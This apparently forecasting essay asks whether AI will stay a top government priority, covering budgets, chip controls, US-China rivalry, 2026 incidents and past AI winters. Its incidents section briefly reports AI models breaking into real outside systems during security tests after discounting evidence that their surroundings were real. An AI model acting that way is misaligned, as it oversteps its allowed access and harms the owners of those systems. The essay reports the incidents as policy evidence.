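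Grants made up $5.05 billion of public AI funding in 2024, about 86 per cent of the total. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, awarded 42 per cent of that grant money and the NSF 38 per cent. Both agencies largely choose among proposals that scientists send in, so if more cancer researchers decide to use machine learning, public spending on AI rises without any politician having ranked AI above anything else. The Pentagon awarded only 2 per cent of the grant money but 74 per cent of the $810 million in contracts and other transactions, which brought its share of the total to about 12 per cent, or roughly $700 million. The true figure is probably higher, because public records of awards leave out classified work.

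Public spending on AI contracts in Europe is fairly close to the American level. Stanford HAI puts it at about $3.7 billion for 2013 to 2024 in the European countries it tracked, compared with about $4.6 billion for American contracts and other transactions. The full American total is more than five times the European figure, but it includes grants, for which no systematic European data exist.

The European figure may also be too high. Many of the awards are framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum value for purchases that an agency may or may not make later, and the records often give the maximum. In 2024, Britain committed $454 million, more than a quarter of its total for the whole period, and Germany committed $207 million, about 40 per cent of its total. These jumps are evidence that officials expected to buy much more AI, but they don't show that the governments spent the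 money.

### Public money beside private money

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI calls the $20.4 billion of public spending modest by comparison, but the public figure covers twelve years. Private investment in 2025 was about 49 times public spending in 2024, the latest year for which public figures are available.

This ratio is poor evidence that AI ranks low. Governments pay for technologies that private investors won't fund, and investors have been eager to fund AI. A White House that cares about AI can speed up permits for data centres, restrict chip exports or ask companies to submit models for testing, and none of this requires much public money. AI climbed the president's agenda without any increase in the budget of the White House science office, which Kratsios runs. The office received $8.0 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the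 request for 2027 is the same, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

The comparison does show that the federal government has little financial influence over the industry. If private investment collapsed, public spending at its 2024 level would replace about 2 per cent of it. To keep development going at the same pace, a president would need sums that Congress has never considered for civilian AI. Lobbying by agencies, contractors and congressional districts that depend on an annual appropriation usually helps a priority last, but fewer of them depend on one for AI because so much of the money is private.

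### The military request for 2027

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for far more AI money than the government had ever spent. Its total budget request was $1.5 trillion, with $1.15 trillion to come through the yearly appropriations process and $350 billion through reconciliation (DefenseScoop, 2026). Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending laws by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice.

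The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, itemises the $350 billion. The largest AI item is $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". The department wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips, bought as the need arose, with a shared system of government-owned computing. The system would include regional centres in the United States and abroad, and container-sized units for troops in the field. Another $500 million would go to projects that automate work such as intelligence reporting and maintenance, and $2.4 billion to "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

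Together these three items come to $48.9 billion, more than twice the total Stanford HAI found for all federal agencies over twelve years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found no money for the infrastructure programme in 2025 or 2026. A request this large shows that the leader who made it cares about AI.

The way the administration requested the money gives less reason to expect lasting support. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon requested mandatory funds for drones, AI and the Golden Dome missile shield. Mandatory funds come from a law outside the annual spending bills. In this case they would be a single large payment, so even if Congress agreed, it would not have to provide a similar sum in 2028. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in a Senate Appropriations Committee statement (2026) that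 deterring America's adversaries was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash".

Congress has used this route for AI before, but for sums many times smaller than the 2027 request. The Senate-passed version of Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill included over $2 billion for AI in defence, energy and homeland security, according to Keegan's *Here's all the AI stuff in Trump's tax bill*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will Trump's Big Beautiful Defense Spending Last* identifies at least $250 million in the bill for the Pentagon's wider AI work.

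Officials' priorities are clearer from what they request when money is short than from their full budget request. In early December 2026, Trump repeated the call for $1.5 trillion to a defence forum in California. Cohen (2026) reports in *BGOV Budget* that officials at the same event were considering a smaller increase in a stopgap bill to rebuild munitions stocks, and that the Pentagon's comptroller put that need at $45 billion, almost the same as the cost of the AI infrastructure. This suggests that AI was not the first priority when money was short, but it does not prove that AI ranks low, because restocking munitions is more urgent than building a computing centre.

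### Drones, labels and renamed programmes

The same request includes $53.6 billion for drones, but judging by the Department of War's own breakdown, the full amount should not be added to the AI total. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and control systems that let uncrewed machines work together. Another $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems and encourage manufacturers to produce more, $14.4 billion would pay for defences against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion would go to logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Someone could make the AI budget look larger or smaller by choosing whether to count all $53.6 billion or only the $4.5 billion.

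The history of the office behind most of this spending also shows that a government can cancel a programme without giving its work lower priority. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. According to Defense One (2026), it stalled amid criticism from Congress and without consistent funding, and in late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A few months later the administration asked for $54.6 billion for the new group, up from $225.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

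Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, with the rest left to reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* includes that $1 billion for the group. This is less than 2 per cent of the full request but more than four times the group's 2026 budget, and it is a better indication of support in Congress than the full request.

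| Programme | President's request for 2027 | House committee's regular spending bill |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6bn, up from $225.9m | $1bn |
| Military AI infrastructure | $46.0bn | Outside the regular bill, since the request relies on reconciliation |
| New Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing | $1.2bn | Nothing |
| National Science Foundation, all fields | 54% cut | 20% cut |

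Secrecy makes such spending harder to track over ten years. The classified $2.4 billion is about 5 per cent of the total for the three AI items, so outsiders can still see most of the request. If the classified share grew, public totals could fall while actual spending rose, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that the government was losing interest in AI.

### Civilian research and the Genesis Mission

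The Genesis Mission has more funding now than at its launch, though it is hard to say how much of that funding is new. FedScoop lists a $320 million investment that the Energy Department announced in December 2025 and a later call for research proposals worth at least $293 million. For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the mission and set up several AI supercomputers.

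At the same time, the administration proposed cutting the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the main federal funder of physics and large research facilities, by about $1.1 billion to $7.1 billion. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* names AI, and the Genesis Mission in particular, as a primary focus of the remaining funding. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the request for all programmes under the department's science chief at $8.38 billion, an increase of only $116 million. The new AI office's budget would therefore be only slightly larger than the cut to the Office of Science.

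The administration wanted to take even that $1.2 billion from funds left over from the 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill in April 2026. The decision may have had little to do with AI, because the committee also left out a larger transfer from the same source for power plants. Still, the office that would run the president's main AI science programme had gained no funding from the committee at that stage.

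In July Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027, so Kovac's account implies that much of the pledge would be existing money, either moved to AI or relabeled as AI. It is difficult to tell from outside whether an agency has cancelled a soil study to pay for an AI laboratory or has kept the study and described its statistics as AI, which raises the reported total without adding any AI work. Researchers have an incentive to help with the relabeling because they know it will help them get funded.

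The cuts also threaten the source of the growth up to 2024. The president asked for a 54 per cent cut to the NSF, and AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the House committee settled on 20 per cent, leaving $7 billion. AI could take a larger share of a smaller NSF and still receive fewer dollars. Its share would then be the better measure of priority, because it shows what officials chose to protect, though the dollar amount would better indicate how much research gets done.

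The testing centre's budget is tiny compared with any of these sums. The 2026 budget provides $1.85 billion for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million is for the centre, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The military computing request is 4,600 times the centre's budget, but testing a model costs far less than building a data centre, so the ratio doesn't show how the government ranks safety against defence. A government needs to spend little on testing, even though it can matter a great deal, and a later Congress could easily double the centre's budget or end it without noticeably changing the totals.

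None of these 2027 figures was final in early December 2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December while negotiations continued. Stopgap laws mostly continue the previous year's funding, which favours established programmes over new ones. Many AI programmes are new, so a few years of stopgaps would slow AI spending even if leaders in Washington remained enthusiastic.

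### Plans that run for years

Multi-year commitments seem better suited to a ten-year question. The proposed authorisation for the testing centre runs to 2032, well into the next president's term. But the 2021 infrastructure law shows how such commitments can fail. Congress provided money in advance for renewable energy, electric vehicles and other technologies that the Biden administration favoured. Five years later, in its budget request for 2027, the Trump administration asked to cancel $15.2 billion that the Energy Department had not yet obligated, in addition to the transfers of this money to AI and power plants. A president elected in 2028 or 2032 could treat unspent AI money the same way, although signed contracts would be much harder to undo.

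China plans over longer periods than the United States. Its current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030, and the next will cover 2031 to 2035. A plan gives ministries and provinces a reason to keep working on a subject after it has left the news, which a yearly American budget request cannot do. But a plan is still closer to an announcement than to spending, and its value as evidence depends on what the state later builds.

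China's AI development plan of July 2017 is old enough to check against what followed. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI supercomputers that China's government owns or shares with companies rose sharply after 2017 and reached 85 by 2025, more than in any other region. The plan was probably not the only cause, since every region wanted more computing as AI improved. Europe and Central Asia went from 3 such machines in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely through a joint European programme, and North America grew nearly sevenfold to 41. Still, the Chinese state followed its plan by adding equipment for eight years.

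Most national AI strategies have far fewer resources behind them. More than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and recent additions include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Stanford HAI treats these documents as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress". By 2025, Latin America and the Caribbean had 8 state-backed supercomputers, the Middle East and North Africa had 3, and South Asia had only 2 or 3. A poor country's government may consider AI very important and still be unable to afford a supercomputer, so the lack of one is weaker evidence of low priority there than it would be in Germany or Japan.

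The count of machines has limits too. It covers large clusters for training advanced models, and it treats a modest university system and a giant one as equal. It also blurs public and private effort, since many governments now rely on OpenAI or Nvidia to build what they call national infrastructure, and companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing. The biggest drawback for a forecaster is that the count is a running total, so it can't fall when governments lose interest. The number of countries that have ever adopted a strategy can't fall either, and both figures will almost certainly be higher by 2036. The number of machines that governments add each year, and the money they set aside to replace ageing ones, would show a loss of priority much sooner.

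## Rivalry between states and security threats as reasons for lasting attention

Budgets and plans show what governments have already committed to AI, but rivalry between states is the best argument that a president in 2036 will still deal with it personally. A government that reduces its AI efforts while a competitor continues risks falling behind, so neither wants to cut back first. Dangerous events, such as AI models breaking into computer systems, also draw governments' attention regardless of rivalry, and several occurred in 2026.

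### How each side's effort sustains the other's

Suppose American leaders believe that better AI will bring military and economic power, and they see China close behind. They spend more on AI, stop China from buying the best chips and take personal charge of the subject. Chinese leaders conclude that AI matters a great deal and that Washington means to use it against them, so they step up their own work. American intelligence agencies report this to the president, who now has more reason to worry.

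Security competition between states doesn't depend on AI's commercial success. A defence ministry compares its systems with the enemy's, so it may keep spending when a company would stop building data centres because customers won't pay enough for them. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that this competition may keep AI spending high for longer even if investors lose faith, because it puts pressure on governments to prop up the market.

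For the argument to hold until 2036, each government needs a visible rival, its leaders must go on believing that being ahead in AI matters, and the two sides must lack a stable agreement to limit the competition. Even then, the loop may be too weak to keep AI in the top tier. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939), and the model is easy to adapt to attention. For two similar countries, it is:

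dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the attention that the two governments give AI, and the left-hand sides are how fast that attention changes. The number k is how strongly a government reacts to its rival, a is how quickly its own attention fades because of cost, boredom and other crises, and g represents its reasons to care about AI even without a rival.

If k is smaller than a, attention settles at g/(a − k). If k is half of a, for example, each government gives AI twice the attention it would without a rival. But if g falls to zero, attention gradually dies away even if the rivalry continues. The race keeps itself going only if k is larger than a. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI, so the model can't produce a forecast. But it does show that rivalry may only amplify other reasons for caring about AI, in which case rivalry would not keep AI a top priority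 if those reasons disappeared.

### What could break the loop

Détente, an easing of hostility, would make each side react less to the other. A treaty could go further, but both sides would have to be able to verify it, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. Negotiating it would also take much of leaders' time; American and Soviet leaders spent decades on nuclear arms control. AI would be more likely to become a lower priority after a successful treaty, when inspectors and diplomats took over the routine work.

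A decisive lead in AI could let the winning government make it less of a priority, much as American spending on space fell once the United States was clearly ahead of the Soviet Union. The effect on the losing government is harder to predict, because it might give up or panic.

Leaders could also decide that the most advanced AI gives little advantage. Bego thinks a market correction could shift competition towards cheaper, open-source models and wider use of AI across the economy. Countries competing to get good-enough models into factories would still be rivals, but industry ministries could handle most of the work.

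A deal between the United States and China might not end the competition, because other governments are joining it. Bego describes a growing number that want their own AI systems because they fear depending on foreign suppliers. Many of these countries are worried about American suppliers, so they have a reason to keep building their own systems even if they don't regard China as a threat.

### American chip controls

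The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips through two changes of president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), the first Trump administration mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei, and the Biden administration added controls on whole classes of chips and the machines that make them. This is good evidence that the policy can last, but weaker evidence that AI will remain a top priority, because a specialist bureau can run export controls for decades without the president's attention.

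Since 2025, though, the president has been closely involved, and has moved policy in both directions. The Commerce Department at first refused to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, but Trump overturned the decision. In January 2026 the department also eased sales of the more powerful H200, judging each licence application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the total computing power sent to China must be less than half of what American customers receive. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

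The Trump administration has sometimes ranked the AI race below its trade truce with China, though it cares a great deal about both. It has allowed sales of good chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought only about winning. Some supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which would make this a dispute about how to win. But trade also played a part. The Congressional Research Service notes that Washington suspended a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies as part of tariff negotiations. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed some chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

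China kept trying to reduce its reliance on American chips after Washington relaxed its export controls. Mayer Brown cites reports that Chinese customs stopped clearing the H200 and that officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary. Ten months later, Bessent was still complaining of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That effort predates the American controls, as Beijing adopted a national plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. In Richardson's model, China has a large g, so American restraint alone would probably not end its interest in AI chips.

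Members of Congress also kept pushing for tighter controls. On 12 January, the day before the Commerce Department loosened its rules on H200 sales, the House passed a bill to restrict China's use of American chips over the internet. Another bill would let Congress review chip licences the way it reviews arms sales.

The administration tightened the rules again on 16 November, after reports that Chinese companies were using Blackwell chips in South-East Asian data centres. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now say who their users are, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security also formally withdrew a broader Biden rule that the administration had never enforced. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)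 states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. The president's security staff took over drafting from a specialist bureau, which indicates that the subject is close to the top of the agenda.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong AI model, keeps the useful replies and trains a weaker model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 Chinese project in which researchers turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models.

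In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and were open to acting on actual theft, but made no concrete promises. Washington also threatened sanctions that month, and Beijing replied that American companies trained their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

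In September three American security agencies publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and a threat to American technological leadership. It adds that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Its immediate recommendations are for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence. Publishing advice takes a government little effort, so the advisory is better evidence of how officials see the rivalry than of how high a priority they give it.

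How long China remains a visible rival also depends partly on how much its progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data mattered just as much. If the official is right, better defences could leave China well behind, and Kratsios has argued that models built this way may not hold up as detection improves. If the other two are right, China will probably stay close enough to worry American presidents whatever the companies do about suspicious accounts.

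### Friendlier summits, continued competition

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, so the year is a fair test of whether warmer relations weaken the competition. At the September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new bilateral dialogue on AI would meet by November. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

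None of this limits how good either country's AI may become. Bessent insisted that American companies had to keep their lead, and Trump used the Shenzhen trip to oppose global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The November chip rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found that the arguments over AI chips and export controls were unresolved after the meeting. The two governments' new Board of Trade seems to leave these subjects "outside the room", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* put it.

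So far, détente has given leaders another reason to talk about AI, and their earlier reasons remain. But Trump likes to make deals in person, and a different president might leave the dialogue to officials. A summit in 2030 at which neither leader raised AI would be a better sign of falling priority than a friendly communiqué.

### Dangerous events and official responses in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Trump's order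 on early government access to advanced models followed in June, and the timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove it.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt by them to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure, the White House accord committed companies to monitor for such break-ins. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned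 formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real. Replacing encryption across a government takes years, and in 2022 Biden had set 2035 as the target for reducing the risk to federal systems from quantum computers. The work could therefore last for most of the decade, but after the first alarm it is technical work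 that presidents would need to hear about only if it went badly.

### Calls to slow down

People who build AI have asked for more government involvement, whereas most industries ask to be left alone. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

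Whatever their motives, these executives can get a president's attention when most campaigners cannot. They are well placed to be what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs because they have proposals ready when each new incident occurs. But as with any big AI law, passing Amodei's plan could make AI a lower priority for the government, because an agency would do the testing and only disputed cases would reach the White House.

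UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. Trump had publicly opposed global AI rules four days earlier. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. The request gives governments a target date, but heads of government don't have to take part.

### Leicht's case against waiting for a shock

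Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that the dramatic event many people in AI policy expect to force politicians to act may never come. Near-misses rarely make national headlines. A test that catches a dangerous model before release is useful in a presentation, but it doesn't change what voters demand. Effective safeguards could also prevent the smaller accidents that would otherwise serve as a warning, so the first visible harm could be a serious attack by determined people.

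Other effects are too slow to attract attention. Leicht expects job losses to appear as slightly fewer openings for each year's graduates, without visible signs such as deserted towns. And when a disaster happens, people may not connect it to AI in time. A cyberattack planned with an AI model's help can look like the work of a skilled criminal gang, so politicians would tighten cybersecurity and leave AI policy unchanged. With an engineered disease, investigators might take years to trace its origin, and by then the public would want to forget the subject.

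The events of 2026 count against part of this. The test break-ins and the cryptographic discovery were close to what Leicht calls near-misses, since neither caused a public catastrophe, yet officials on both sides of the Atlantic responded. However, Leicht was mainly concerned with shocks that change mass politics, and security agencies can respond without such a shock. The companies also reported these events themselves, so nobody had to work out whether AI was involved. Criminals who use a stolen or freely available model will not report it, so Leicht's warning about slow attribution still applies to the attacks that would do the most harm.

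### Whether repeated incidents build attention or dull it

Leicht also suspects that the first real shock has the greatest political effect, because politicians will have taken positions and drafted laws by the time of the next one. This argument is more convincing about the direction of AI policy than about how much attention AI gets. A senator who already has a view on AI may not change it after a second disaster, but will still have to spend time dealing with that disaster.

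Experience with ordinary cybersecurity suggests that repeated incidents do attract less attention when they are alike. The theft of personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 caused an uproar. Large thefts have continued since, but company lawyers and specialist agencies now handle most of them. However, when an attack in May 2021 shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, Biden signed an order on cybersecurity within a week. The shutdown led to queues at petrol stations, which made it more visible to the public than the theft of data.

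AI incidents kept changing in 2026, from a model too good at hacking for general release, to real break-ins, to new attacks on cryptography. As long as AI keeps improving, new incidents are likely to be different enough to interest a head of government. If progress plateaus, incidents would become more repetitive, and the agencies and hotlines that governments set up after the early ones could handle them. One sign of this would be a change in who responds for the government. If a president speaks after the first break-in but an agency spokesman speaks after the tenth, and the two break-ins are similar in size, AI has probably become a lower priority.

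## Why governments cut AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s

By the usual account, governments have cut back on AI twice before. An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for and interest in AI after the technology disappoints expectations. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. AI was not a top priority before either, and most of the people who withdrew the money ran agencies and research councils. The two winters are therefore better evidence of why funders lose patience than of how a president's priorities change.

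### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. From the mid-1950s the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for programs to translate Russian scientific papers into English. In April 1964 they had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) set up to judge the results, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as its chair.

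*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) describes how the committee first asked whether heavy users of Russian translations might do better to learn Russian, which studies suggested would take 200 hours or less. It then looked for a shortage of translators and found none. No government translator posts were vacant, and one agency had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 a month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text, while outside contractors could deliver one in 65. The committee concluded in 1966 that there was "no emergency in the field of translation" and no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

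*Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the committee's report (National Academies Press), puts the cost of machine translation research at about $20 million over ten years, more than the government spent on translation in a year. Hutchins checked the appendix and thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, because the total also covered computer equipment and unrelated linguistics.

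Large-scale American funding stopped for about twenty years, but the committee probably gets too much blame. Georgetown University's project, which it singled out for criticism, had received no money since 1963, and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended. Two others continued into the 1970s. Some sponsors had evidently already lost confidence, and the report gave the rest a respectable reason to stop funding. The committee was right that the translations were poor, but it considered only the government's need to read Russian and ignored businesses that might want other languages translated.

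### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA

Most American AI money came from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (called ARPA until 1972). In the 1960s DARPA supported a few well-connected laboratories and asked for little in return. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

On 19 November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Its supporters were worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, not about AI in particular. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much as the agency tightened its control, but the laboratories had to write more reports and produce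 more tangible results.

DARPA ended some programmes. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition and intended to follow it with five more. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words, but advisers settled on 1,000. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had agreed on the details of the test beforehand, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure. The agency cancelled the second five years, then returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984.

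DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which especially hurt the Stanford Research Institute. A Pentagon review panel had raised doubts about the field, and George Heilmeier, a former industrial research manager who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted work with a definite military purpose. The law required research to be relevant to the military, but the director decided how relevant it had to be. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes Heilmeier as the first prominent example of a director who took a narrow view of what was useful to the armed services.

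### Lighthill and the cuts in Britain

In Britain the decision lay with the Science Research Council, which paid for most university work on AI. Applications were increasing, and the University of Edinburgh, the main centre, wanted an expensive American computer. Edinburgh's senior researchers were also quarrelling about what AI was for. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the council heard of the discord and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review it. The review was less independent than it looked, because the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, as Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?*

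The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with a survey on which Lighthill spent two months. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but mainly criticised the work meant to connect them, which he called "building robots". Programs that managed a tabletop of coloured blocks failed on anything larger because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of the problem that a faster computer hardly helps. Lighthill reasoned that if the connecting work had failed, there might be no single field of AI to fund.

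Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, replied in the same volume that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. After an inquiry in 1974, the university put most of its AI work into one department and moved Michie to a separate unit. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

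Howe describes a decade of lost confidence in AI among British academics and funders but doesn't say how much funding was cut. In his talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who joined Edinburgh in 1971, recalls drastic cuts in Britain and around the world. Disappointing results made AI vulnerable, as did a feud in one laboratory and a funder that seems to have had doubts before it commissioned the Lighthill report.

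### Haigh's case that the first winter never happened

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual story of an AI winter in the 1970s. By Haigh's count, membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241. It reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh thinks the story of a winter comes from a few famous laboratories that had lost easy money, because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

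Membership is weak evidence about funding, since students can join a society whether or not governments are paying for research. Some of the growth came from the expansion of computing. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. But the National Research Council's finding about the top three laboratories supports Haigh on funding as well, at least for the United States. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said of the Lighthill report that "it didn't affect this country".

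Haigh is probably right that there was no general collapse. American funders dropped machine translation and cut robotics, and British funders lost confidence in much of the field, but these were separate decisions made over about ten years. Haigh has since spoken of a "frost" at the elite laboratories, according to TWiT's *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Mostly a Marketing Term*. The dispute gives forecasters reason not to judge a government's interest by complaints from its best-known grant holders, or by the size of the field, which can grow while officials lose interest.

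### How fear of Japan brought the money back

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would reason with logic and run many operations in parallel. It spent a little over 50 billion yen, about $400 million. One strong influence was Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the logic programming language Prolog that David Warren had developed when funding was scarce after the Lighthill report.

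Japan had already overtaken American makers of televisions and motorcycles, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford warned that computers would be next unless Washington invested heavily. He specialised in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human experts. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, with $1 billion planned over ten years. To interest the armed services, DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a battle management system.

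The National Research Council's figures show what this did to federal spending on AI research. The table adds DARPA's basic and applied research together.

| Year | All federal AI research ($m) | Growth | DARPA's part ($m) | DARPA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | | 77.6 | 73% |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 49% | 112.1 | 71% |
| 1986 | 252.0 | 60% | 179.0 | 71% |
| 1987 | 257.0 | 2% | 179.5 | 70% |
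| 1988 | 274.0 | 7% | 187.0 | 68% |

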